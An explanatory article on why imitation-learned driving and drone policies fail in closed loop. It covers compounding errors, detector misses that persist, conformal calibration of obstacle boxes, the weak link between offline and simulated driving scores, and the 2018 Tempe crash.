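All the recordings near zero start with y = 0. Each plant has its own expert, but in these states both experts send u = −0.375z and v = 0. This keeps y at zero and halves z at every step, so the recordings from the two plants are identical. The experts would respond differently if y were not zero, but these recordings include no such states.

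An imitator that copies the experts also sends −0.375z, which cancels the link that kept y from growing in plant 1. It must also respond to y, and because it is smooth, its response is close to a × y for some constant a when y is small. Each step then multiplies y by 1.25 + a in plant 1 and by −0.9375 + a in plant 2. So y shrinks in plant 1 only if a is between −2.25 and −0.25, and in plant 2 only if a is between −0.0625 and 1.9375. No value of a satisfies both conditions, and the best compromise, about −0.156, lets y grow by 9% per step in either plant.

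Something also has to push y away from zero initially, so the researchers added a separate region of states where the expert's actions follow an irregular curve that no finite set of recordings determines exactly. The imitator's first action there is slightly wrong, so y starts out small but not zero.

Sending no commands would be safe in both plants, but it would imitate the experts poorly on the recorded states. The difficulty therefore comes from not knowing which plant the imitator is controlling. With known dynamics, the imitator could be restricted to policies that keep that plant stable, although finding a good one might take a lot of computation.

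The theorem also covers imitators that add random noise that doesn't depend on the state. It doesn't cover policies that have memory, change their response abruptly or add noise that varies with the state, and some such policies can avoid the exponential growth on these plants. But Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that if the plant may be unstable without a controller and its state has enough dimensions, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

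They then trained networks on a four-dimensional version of the stable problem, using 8,192 recorded trajectories, and ran the trained networks for up to 32 steps. As training went on, the cloned network's error on held-out expert data fell, but its deviation when it controlled the plant rose. Random commands caused larger errors than the learned policies at first but smaller ones over longer runs, because they left the plant's own stability intact. The researchers had designed this plant to make imitation fail, so the simulation confirms that the mechanism affects real networks but not that it is common.

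### What can keep the errors from compounding?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, had already shown that quadratic growth can be avoided in some settings without new data. They count the drives in which the expert and the imitator disagree, rather than the individual steps. The two pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that a drive contains a disagreement is the same whichever is driving. The imitator's extra loss is at most this probability times T, the largest possible loss for a drive.

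On its own, this is no better than the older bound, but the new method needs fewer recordings. Foster and colleagues train the policy with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises it more heavily the less probability it gives to the expert's actual choice. With n recorded drives, the probability of a disagreement somewhere in a drive falls in proportion to 1/n, however long the drives are. The older analysis proved only that the error rate per step falls as 1/n, which allows the probability per drive to be proportional to T/n. The worst-case bound is therefore now proportional to T/n instead of T²/n.

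This requires a deterministic expert, a network that can represent the expert's policy exactly, and the same network parameters at every step. Human driving probably violates the first two conditions, since drivers vary from day to day and use mirrors, sounds and memories that a forward camera doesn't record. Foster and colleagues caution that their result may not account for practical problems such as a network that cannot represent the expert.

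The argument also requires the learner to match the expert's actions exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic for continuous actions. From n exact samples of a smooth curve, a learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n and still never output the exact value. A steering angle of 2.01 degrees instead of 2.00 would count as a mistake, so nearly every drive would contain a disagreement and the bound would be useless.

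Another remedy is to record a wider range of states. In the two-plant example, a few recordings with y away from zero would show which plant it was and how its expert responds. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the expert keeps the plant stable, both policies are smooth, and the expert's states are spread out enough at every step, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows at most in proportion to T. But a very good driver tends to produce narrow data, because the car rarely leaves the centre of the lane.

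*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two methods roboticists already use to work around this problem. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy observes the state, chooses a sequence of commands and carries them all out before it observes the state again. If the plant is stable on its own, deviations shrink during the sequence, before the policy can react badly to them. The researchers proved that, for long enough sequences, the policy's error in operation is at most a constant times its error on the expert's recordings, however long it runs. The required sequence length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the plant's stability. The proof also assumes that the learned policy would stabilise some model of the plant, though the model need not be accurate.

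In a simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, carrying out slightly longer sequences of predicted commands, known as chunking, greatly improved the success rate. Predicting long sequences was not enough if the robot carried out only the first command each time. But chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without constant feedback.

This remedy is harder to use for obstacle avoidance. A car whose steering is slightly off-centre keeps turning, so its position is not stable without feedback. A car that follows a planned path with a conventional tracking controller is a better candidate, like a robot arm whose low-level controller tracks a target position. Even then, the policy cannot respond to a pedestrian who steps out mid-sequence. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the plant moves in a fully predictable way.

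The other method also works for plants that are unstable on their own, provided the expert keeps them stable and both the plant and the policies are smooth. The expert stays in control, but the equipment adds random noise to each command before carrying it out. The recordings contain the clean command, so they show how the expert recovers from small disturbances. Zhang and colleagues proved that the error grows at most in proportion to T when about half the recordings are made this way and half without noise. On HalfCheetah the method performed about as well as DAgger, although the researchers collected all the data at once and never ran an unfinished policy. When they recorded the noisy commands instead of the clean ones, the method performed extremely badly.

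Adding noise to the commands has its own risks. In the HalfCheetah experiments, the largest noise shifted each command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Disturbing a car's steering that much on a motorway would be dangerous, but with smaller disturbances the recordings cover a narrower band around the expert's path. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for delicate robot tasks.

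### What a worst-case theorem implies for one vehicle

The exponential result proves that a smooth imitator will fail on some stable plant, but it doesn't establish how likely a particular car is to be such a plant. Car engineers usually have a good model of how their vehicle responds to steering and braking, which puts them in a much better position than the imitator in the proof. However, they rarely have a comparable model of what their perception network will output from an unfamiliar position. Foster and colleagues also ran experiments on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and the imitator's shortfall, measured on a scale that doesn't depend on the horizon, did not grow as the runs became longer.

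The theorem does show that a low error on the expert's recordings does not guarantee a low error in the loop. In the four-dimensional simulation, developers who watched only the held-out error would have kept training while the policy got worse at controlling the plant. Developers have to run the policy to measure how fast errors grow in a particular vehicle, for example with the small deliberate disturbances that *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* proposes. The result applies to the policy they tested and the states in which they disturbed it.

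## What goes wrong in perception-based obstacle avoidance?

A vehicle crashes if its detector keeps missing an obstacle until it is too late to stop or steer away. How long a detector's misses last therefore matters more than how many frames it gets wrong.

Take a car that travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres to stop. If an obstacle becomes visible at 60 metres, the car has 27 metres left before it must brake, or about 1.3 seconds. At 10 frames a second, the detector gets about 13 chances. (This ignores the time the brakes take to respond.)

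Detector A misses the obstacle on 10% of frames, and its misses are independent. The probability that it misses the obstacle on all 13 frames is 0.1^13, or one in ten trillion. Even if the software waits for three detections before it brakes, to avoid braking for false detections such as shadows, the probability of fewer than three in time is below one in a billion.

Detector B finds 99% of obstacles in every frame and never detects the other 1%. Its per-frame miss rate is 1%, a tenth of detector A's, but a car using detector B hits one obstacle in a hundred.

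The chance of missing an obstacle also depends on the car's speed. At 25 m/s the stopping distance is 52 metres, which leaves only three frames in which to detect an obstacle in time to stop. Detector A, though unchanged, now misses one obstacle in a thousand in all three frames.

### Why do misses persist?

*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that a detector's misses are correlated over time because whether it finds an object depends largely on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. A detector that misses a dark lorry at dusk, for example, is likely to miss it again a tenth of a second later. The paper models this with a hidden yes-or-no variable for each object, its detectability, which occasionally switches between frames.

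Suppose a detector misses 1% of frames on average, but has a 90% chance of missing the next frame after each miss. The probability that it misses all of 13 consecutive frames is 0.01 × 0.9^12 ≈ 0.003, or about one in 350. If its misses were independent, the probability would be 0.01^13, or 10^-26. Both detectors would get the same average score on a frame-by-frame test.

Some measures do follow objects over time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a vehicle need not detect an object in every frame, and suggests counting the objects that are "mostly tracked", meaning for more than 80% of the time they are in view. But a detector could track an obstacle for 85% of a ten-second approach and miss it for 1.5 seconds in a row, which is longer than the example car can safely go without detecting it. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) instead uses short windows, and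 treats a miss as persistent if it covers at least 10 of 15 frames at 30 frames a second, because it estimates the critical reaction time at about half a second. The right window depends on the vehicle's speed and brakes, so it can't be chosen from the detector alone.

Persistence also makes testing require more data, because testers have to count obstacles instead of frames. To show with 95% confidence that a detector completely misses fewer than 1% of obstacles, they need to test it on about 300 different obstacles without a complete miss.

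### A small drone in a forest

An obstacle can also go undetected because the camera is pointing elsewhere. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) reports this problem on a 420-gram drone that flew among trees with a single forward-facing camera. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed while a simple learned controller used image features, such as texture and apparent motion, to move it left or right. The researchers trained the controller with DAgger, so after the first round the drone flew itself while a human pilot supplied the commands he would have given.

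The first policy, trained only on the pilot's own flights, sometimes flew the drone into large trees in the middle of the image. The pilot had avoided trees early, so his recordings lacked the hard turns the drone needed close to a trunk. In later rounds the drone rarely made this mistake, although in a denser forest its performance fell slightly after the second round and improved in the third.

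Good corrections were hard to collect. Without feedback from the drone, the pilot tended to turn too hard, and a policy that copied those turns could quickly get worse. The researchers added a line to the video showing roughly where his command would take the drone, and let him label the recordings at a third of their speed. He also took control when a crash seemed likely, so the data contain few moments just before a collision.

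Of the remaining failures, 31.7% involved branches, leaves and similar obstacles that even the pilot found hard to see. Another 29.3% came from the camera's narrow field of view. Typically, the drone steered away from a tree until the tree left the image. Then another tree came into view, and the drone turned back and hit the first one sideways. Each command could be reasonable for its own image, so testing on single images might miss the error. More corrections of the same kind would not help much, because the controller kept no memory of what it had seen.

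After all three rounds, the drone flew about 50 metres per failure in a park with one tree per 12 × 12 metres, and about 40 metres per failure in a forest with one per 3 × 3 metres. Excluding failures caused by the narrow view or by foliage, it flew about 120 metres per failure in both places. The pilot flew more than 220 metres in the park without hitting a tree, and about 80 metres per failure in the forest.

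### The same failures in newer systems

A larger network and more data do not necessarily solve these problems. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a network on about 5.5 million frames from an expert program that flew a simulated drone through forests with full knowledge of the map. The network's median error was 0.02 m/s on held-out frames from the expert's flights. When the network controlled the drone, it completed none of 60 missions.

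To find out why, Lee replaced the network's inputs with ones from other frames. Replacing the camera image changed the network's command by a median of 0.01 m/s, while replacing the previous command changed it by 0.85 m/s. The network had learned to repeat its last command and almost ignored the camera. Repeating the last command works well on the expert's recordings, because consecutive commands there differ by only about 0.02 m/s, but it doesn't steer a drone around obstacles such as trees. When Lee withheld the previous command, the network copied the drone's measured velocity instead.

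One round of DAgger raised the success rate to 21% of 180 missions. It fell to 13% after a second round, and four variants trained on a third round reached between 11% and 16%. Lee trained each variant only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The expert's knowledge of the map may explain part of the plateau. On the expert's own flights, 3.7% of its commands were blind, meaning that they pointed outside the camera's 73-degree view or to where the depth reading was invalid. On states that the learner had reached, 34% of the expert's commands were blind. An expert with a map can safely move sideways out of trouble, but a learner that sees only the current image cannot tell when this is safe. A rule-based safety layer that remembered 15 seconds of depth readings and limited blind movement raised the first DAgger policy's success rate to 52%, though its other rules may account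 for some of the gain.

In *ClearNav*, Azad, Huang and Li (2026) also blame most collisions of earlier drone policies on flying in directions outside the camera's view. They trained a new policy with penalties for flying sideways, not facing the direction of travel, and flying fast near obstacles. In 18 new simulated settings, the new policy collided on 2.9% of flights, compared with 8.2% for the older one, and flew faster on average.

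The researchers have weaker evidence for the cause than for the improvement. On four of the settings, a policy trained with only the speed penalty reduced collisions from 8.4% to 2.6%. That penalty is unrelated to where the camera points, and they did not test the other two penalties separately. Tests in familiar conditions can also miss such an improvement. In scenes like those used for training, the policy with the speed penalty and the older one both collided about 1% of the time.

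### Thin and moving obstacles

Branches and leaves still cause problems in real flights. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) reports that a drone completed 12 of 15 flights at a target speed of 1 m/s in the hardest forest tested, where thin obstacles were difficult to see. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 14 successes in 17 indoor flights. There was almost no loss of performance among poles, but some flights failed among plants and clutter.

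Lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, shares this weakness with cameras. In *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (2025), a drone with lidar completed only 6 of 15 flights in a difficult forest. It hit small branches 22 times, and four of those collisions ended the flight. If a lidar's beams are one degree apart, they are about 9 centimetres apart at a distance of 5 metres, so a branch can fit between them. *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates* (Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2022) proves safety for a robot that steers directly from lidar readings, but only if no obstacle has spikes thinner than the gap between beams. Its model also leaves out sensor noise. These assumptions are reasonable in a corridor but don't hold in a forest.

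Moving obstacles leave less time to recover from a miss. In Azad and colleagues' simulations, when obstacles crossed the drone's path at 5 m/s, the policy with only the speed penalty succeeded in 33% of flights and the older policy in 38%. Neither policy was trained with moving obstacles. The drone in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also trained only among static obstacles, succeeded in 64% of 100 simulated trials with dense moving obstacles. In real flights, it completed all 10 against an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s, but ten flights are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for test samples.

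### Calibrating a detector that changes the route

Engineers can allow for a detector's unavoidable errors by enlarging the boxes it draws around obstacles, so that the planner keeps farther away from them. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) calculated how much to enlarge the boxes for a four-legged robot crossing a room full of chairs. 3DETR, a network already trained by other researchers, draws three-dimensional boxes around the chairs, and a planner finds a route through the space that appears free.

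Enlarging the detector's boxes to cover its measured errors can change the robot's route and expose it to larger errors. Suppose engineers run a 0.5-metre-wide robot in some test rooms, and it heads for a 0.65-metre gap between the boxes around two chairs. Along this route, the real chairs stick out of their boxes by at most 0.1 metres, so the engineers enlarge each box by 0.1 metres on every side. The gap shrinks to 0.45 metres, so the robot now goes around the back, where the detector misjudges one chair by 0.5 metres. Even with the larger box, 0.4 metres of that chair extend into space that the planner treats as free. The engineers could measure again on the new route, but the new correction might change the route once more.

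Dixit and colleagues avoid this by calibrating for the worst position in each room, whether or not the robot would go there:

1. They simulate 400 rooms, each with one to five chairs, and choose 2,000 positions that the planner can use.
2. In each room, they find the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes contain all visible parts of the chairs from every one of those positions. This gives one number per room.
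3. They sort the 400 numbers and choose one near the top as the enlargement for all future rooms.

The third step is *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to set a limit for the next one. If a new room comes from the same source as the 400, its number is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the 341st smallest of the original numbers is at most 60/401, or 15%. Dixit and colleagues choose a slightly higher place to allow for an unlucky set of calibration rooms. Since each room's number covers all 2,000 positions, the limit holds for any route between them.

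With a target of 85%, this method enlarges the boxes by 0.73 metres on each side. For comparison, calibrating the detector on its errors averaged over positions as well as rooms enlarges them by only 0.02 metres. The detector does well from most positions, so the few bad ones have little effect on the average.

An extra 0.73 metres around every chair could easily block the whole room. To prevent this, the robot combines its views as it walks and treats a place as occupied only if every view so far has marked it occupied. This is safe as long as each enlarged box contains the real chair, because the overlap of the boxes then contains it too. The planner also avoids any state from which a collision would be inevitable and stays out of areas the robot has not yet seen.

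The researchers then tested both calibrations on a real robot in 30 room layouts. With the worst-case calibration, the robot was safe in 90% of trials. With the averaged calibration, it mistook part of a chair for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

Another simulation experiment changed the planner to put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal. With the averaged calibration, the share of trials with a misdetection rose from 54% to 64%, while collisions fell from 14% to 2%. With the worst-case calibration, misdetections rose from 0% to 2%, and there were no collisions with either planner. The new routes happened to be safer for the robot with the averaged calibration, but no one could have predicted this from its calibration data.

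### How far does the guarantee reach?

The 85% target means that the planner may mistake part of a chair for free space in up to 15% of rooms. This may be acceptable for a robot that walks at up to 0.8 m/s among chairs, but not for a car among pedestrians. A stricter target needs far more data. To limit such mistakes to at most one environment in a million, conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 calibration environments. With fewer, it can't give any finite bound.

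Enlarging the boxes also doesn't help when a detector like B outputs no box for the only chair in a room. The worst-case method at least counts that room as a failure, whereas a per-frame score would average the miss with results from other frames. But if 1% of rooms contain such a chair, the method cannot guarantee 99.9% safety at any box size.

The guarantee also covers only static obstacles and only the 2,000 sampled positions in each room, so a detector could still fail between samples. New rooms must come from the same source as the calibration rooms. The real trials did not strictly meet this condition, since their rooms contained four to eight chairs instead of the one to five used in calibration. The trials are evidence that the method tolerates some change, but they don't confirm the 85% figure on their own, because three failures in 30 trials are compatible with a true failure rate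 of up to about 24%.

Dixit and colleagues could make the method less cautious by using some of the data to train the detector, 3DETR, further. When they used 200 of the 400 simulated rooms for this training and the other 200 for calibration, the enlargement fell to 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 rooms for training and 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 metres and the robot reached its goal in 76% of trials.

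### Can calibration follow a changing policy?

Planning for the worst position is cautious, so other researchers try to estimate how much the new policy changes the data. One option is to reweight the calibration data. If the new policy visits the back of a chair ten times as often as the old one, each error measured there counts ten times. But reweighting can't make up for positions that the old policy never visited. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that the weights are hard to calculate for data with many dimensions, such as camera images, and that this has limited the practical use of such methods.

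*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the possible states into regions and calibrates a motion predictor separately in each one, with an allowance for changes within a region. The method needs calibration data from every region the vehicle may enter, but such data can be scarce for dangerous states, as with the landing system's empty cells.

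Pedestrians add a further difficulty because they react to the car. A pedestrian may wait for a fast car but cross in front of a slow one, so a new driving policy changes both what the car's sensors detect and what people do. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The car's plan depends on how much room pedestrians need, which in turn depends on the plan.

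Their method changes the plan in small steps. The car starts with a margin large enough to be safe, for example 2 metres around each pedestrian's predicted path. After driving with this plan for a while, it may turn out that pedestrians nearly always stay within 1.2 metres. Before the planner adopts a smaller margin, it has to allow for how they might respond to the new plan. The researchers assume a limit of the form

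change in the pedestrian's path ≤ β × change in the car's commands

where β is a constant that depends on how strongly pedestrians respond and how far ahead the car plans. If a new plan could shift a pedestrian's path by up to 0.3 metres, the margin must be at least 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 metres. The car then drives with the new plan, collects new data and repeats the process.

This provably keeps each new plan safe with the chosen probability, provided that the limit holds. The limit probably holds for a pedestrian who walks along a pavement and drifts slightly away from passing cars. It is much less plausible for a pedestrian at the kerb deciding whether to cross. If the car slows very slightly, that pedestrian may step out instead of waiting, so a tiny change in the car's commands can move the pedestrian's path by several metres.

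## Do offline scores and component tests predict behaviour on the road?

Developers can't try every new driving policy on public roads, so they usually score each one first on recordings of human driving and then on how it drives in a simulator. Researchers have compared the two scores since at least 2018 and have often found that they rank policies differently.

### How the two kinds of score work

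In an open-loop evaluation, the policy receives data from one moment of a recorded drive and plans a path for the next few seconds. The testers measure how far this path lies from the one the human took. If the two are 0.2 metres apart after one second, 0.4 after two and 0.9 after three, the average path error is 0.5 metres. The test then moves to the next moment in the recording, with the car wherever the human drove it.

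This measure counts any departure from the human's choice as an error. If the human changes lane to pass a slow lorry and the policy plans to stay behind it, the error may be several metres although both plans are safe. Yet an error of only 0.3 metres can be enough to hit a cyclist. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that two paths with similar errors can feel very different if one involves needless hard braking.

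In a closed-loop evaluation, the simulator carries out the first part of the plan, moves the car and gives the policy new inputs from the new position. The nuPlan benchmark does this with 15-second scenarios taken from 1,300 hours of real driving. It gives points for progress, comfort and distance from other vehicles, and usually reduces the score to zero if the car causes a collision. In the non-reactive version, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements even if the tested car is in their way. In the reactive version, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for acceleration that is more than twenty years old:

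acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap it should keep, while a and δ are constants. On an empty road the vehicle speeds up until v reaches v₀, and it brakes when the gap gets too short.

### Early comparisons

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and had them attempt 25 trips per test. Among the half with the lowest steering errors on recordings, the correlation between squared error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. Two of the networks had similar errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed made a large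 mistake in a turn, which barely affected its average error.

The offline score became more useful when the researchers added images from two cameras that pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, which raised the correlation to 0.77. These images resemble what a car sees after it has turned away from the expert's path, so they test whether the network would steer back. Using the absolute error instead of the squared error raised the correlation for the front camera to 0.61. Adding up errors over consecutive frames brought no improvement, which is surprising because a lasting bias to one side is more dangerous than errors that cancel out.

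Codevilla and colleagues also tried the scores on a typical developer's task, choosing the best of several versions that differ in one respect, such as the amount of training data. Choosing the version with the lowest squared error found the best driver in 6 of 12 cases, compared with four or five for guessing. Choosing the version whose steering was least often off by at least 10% of the correct angle found the best driver in 10.

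Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that planners with higher scores of one kind could even have lower scores of the other. They tested planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and scored each planner from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (small network) | 86 | 54 |
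| Urban Driver (network) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (network) | 64 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 100 | 80 |

PDM-Open receives only the car's own motion and the centreline of its route, with no information about other vehicles, yet it had the best open-loop score of any planner tested. When it controlled the car, its small errors added up, and in one example the car left the road. Changes to a single planner could also move the two scores in opposite directions. When a version without the centreline received the car's motion over the previous two seconds, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score fell from 51 to 38. The planner may have learned to continue its past motion, much as the drone network in Lee's experiment learned to repeat its last command.

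The planner with which Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan competition shows that the open-loop score can have little to do with driving. The simulator's controller steers and sets the speed using only the first two seconds of a plan, but the open-loop score covers eight. The researchers therefore took the planner PDM-Closed and let a network adjust only the part of its plan after two seconds. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop score stayed at 92 because the car followed the same first two seconds as before.

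### The planner that could not see

The same problem affected nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore that many researchers used to compare planners. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that used no camera or lidar data, only the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, plus a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. They called the network an "impractical toy", but its average path error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two well-known planners that use cameras.

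Some of this success came from the inputs. Following common practice, the researchers derived the turn command from where the car actually went over the next three seconds, so the input contained a hint about the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, also suspected that the recent positions leaked information, and removed them. The error was still only 0.35 metres. Even a rule that kept the car going straight at its current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, lower than that of a version of UniAD given no information about the car's own motion.

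Offline planning scores on the nuScenes dataset may not predict behaviour on the road, mainly because 73.9% of the data show a car driving straight. When Li and colleagues gave the driving model VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths hardly got worse. When they set its speed input to 100 m/s, it planned absurd paths.

The collision figures in these tests are weak evidence too. The planner without cameras had a collision rate of 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for VAD, a difference of two or three cases in 4,819. The usual collision check also divided the road into half-metre squares, which were so coarse that it counted about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions. Li and colleagues added a test for paths that cross the edge of the road. Driving straight ahead crossed it in 8.6% of cases, compared with 1.6% for the best version of UniAD, so a better offline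 score can expose at least the crudest shortcut.

### Do newer offline scores predict driving better?

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, still uses recordings but no longer measures the distance from the human's path. It checks whether a planned four-second path would cause a collision or leave the road while the other vehicles follow their recorded movements. Its score is

collision × road × (5 × time margin + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

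where the first two terms fall to zero for a serious violation.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of offline score with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores rank the methods in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. Since a lower path error is better, a path error that predicted the driving score well would have a correlation near −1 with it.

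Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving performance across seven methods, which is not statistically significant. The correlation calculated from their table is about −0.14. Removing just TCP, an older planner with by far the largest path error, changes this to +0.37, which means that among the other six, planners with larger errors tend to drive better.

NAVSIM's score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. But its collision term, the part most directly about safety, reached only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress. One reason is that the collision term hardly varied, as every method scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100. SafeDrive scored best on collisions, staying on the road and time margin, but came fifth of the eight in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for driving too slowly. This doesn't quite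 fit their description of the test, because the version used for these eight results counts slow driving separately from the driving score.

These samples are tiny. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1, and the one for the 0.45 from about −0.4 to 0.9, so they are too few to show that the whole score predicts better than its collision term. For path error, the interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.7. The results also come from different papers, whose methods differ in sensors, network size and training data. The same method can vary by about 5 points between runs, more than the gap between some methods ranked next to each other.

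In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of mixed sources by training five planners on the same data and testing them in simulated copies of 15 Beijing intersections. This time the planner without perception did badly on both kinds of test. Its path error was 8.36 metres, and it completed 1% of its trips. Continuing as before is usually the wrong plan at an intersection. But VAD had the lowest path error, 0.89 metres, and a driving score of only 62, while UniAD had an error of 1.08 metres and a score of 78.

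Path error therefore separated the very poor planners from the competent ones, but didn't identify the best. The same pattern may explain why TCP has such a large influence on Wang and colleagues' result. It may also have lowered the correlations that Codevilla and colleagues found, since they excluded the half of their networks with the largest errors. A developer could reasonably use path error on varied recordings to reject a planner, but not to choose between two good ones. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, likewise concludes that distance-based scores alone are limited evidence of safe driving.

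The mismatch also occurs outside driving. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) describes experiments that varied how strongly a learned prediction model responded in several simulated control tasks. In one setting of a task called Reacher, halving the response made the model's predictions less accurate but increased its closed-loop success.

### When offline scores do track driving

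The strongest evidence in favour of offline scores comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), by the robotaxi company Waymo. Waymo trained 84 models of one simple design, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to predict how vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians would move. As the computing budget grew, the prediction loss on recordings fell along a smooth curve. Waymo then adapted models from this series to drive a car in 30-second simulations, and the number of failed scenarios fell along a similar curve.

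To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted each model until it was about as assertive as the others, since a cautious policy may avoid collisions just by hanging back. They argue that earlier studies found a mismatch because those studies compared models with different designs, sizes and training goals.

That is plausible, but the closed-loop score also partly measured imitation. A scenario counted as failed if the policy caused a collision or travelled much farther or less far than the human driver had. A model that predicts human driving better will do better on the two distance criteria, whether or not it is safer. The published curve combines all three criteria, so it doesn't show how collisions alone changed.

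Offline scores may also fail to predict driving performance among models that share a design. Codevilla and colleagues compared closely related versions, and squared error still identified the best driver only half the time. Making a model larger and training it on more data may improve most of its abilities together, while changing the cameras or loss function can improve one ability at the expense of another. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) supports the first point. In its simulations, collisions and departures from the road fell as the number of training scenes increased, although the gains for the model trained by imitation levelled off at around 20,000 scenes.

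### Simulation is only a proxy too

All of these studies treat the simulator's result as the right answer. But in the nuPlan table, the human's own drive scores 94 in non-reactive traffic and only 80 in reactive traffic, where PDM-Closed scores 92. The human's score probably drops because the simulated vehicles don't do what the real ones did, so the recorded movements no longer fit the traffic around them. The scores in reactive traffic are therefore weak evidence that PDM-Closed, a set of simple rules, drives better than the humans in the recordings.

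Simulated tests may also favour certain planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, acknowledges that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage because the simulated vehicles around it follow nearly the same rules. Another planner, PDM-Closed, chooses between possible plans using a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's own score.

nuPlan's most important simplification for learned perception is that it gives every planner the exact position and speed of everything nearby, so it can't be used to test what happens when a detector misses a pedestrian for 13 frames in a row. CARLA does generate camera images, but a network may make different mistakes on them than on real ones. In DriveE2E, the other vehicles also replay their recorded movements, so they don't respond to the tested car.

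Scores also depend on what the benchmark chooses to measure. Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation, and the factor for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route therefore scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without hitting anything. The rules for slow driving also affect the score, and the planner Hydra-NeXt gets 66 under one version of them and 74 under another.

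The literature lacks a study that compares simulator scores with crashes on real roads for a range of policies. Codevilla and colleagues expected their general conclusion to carry over to real cars but weren't sure about the details. Eight years later, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* still lists the shortage of real-vehicle evaluation as an open problem. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says it is unclear whether current offline tests reflect performance on the road at all.

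### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Vehicle records can show how individual components behaved in a real failure on the road, but only if someone publishes the data. The best-documented case is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, obtained the car's internal records and published its findings in 2019.

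The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 70 km/h, the car was then roughly 110 metres away, more than three times the stopping distance of the earlier example car at a similar speed. But the software changed its classification of her several times, switching between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and never identified her as a pedestrian.

Whenever Herzberg's classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go next. A person who has walked steadily from left to right for two seconds will probably continue, but the software could not infer direction from a single position. It treated an unknown object without a history as stationary, so it repeatedly predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was, outside the car's path. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

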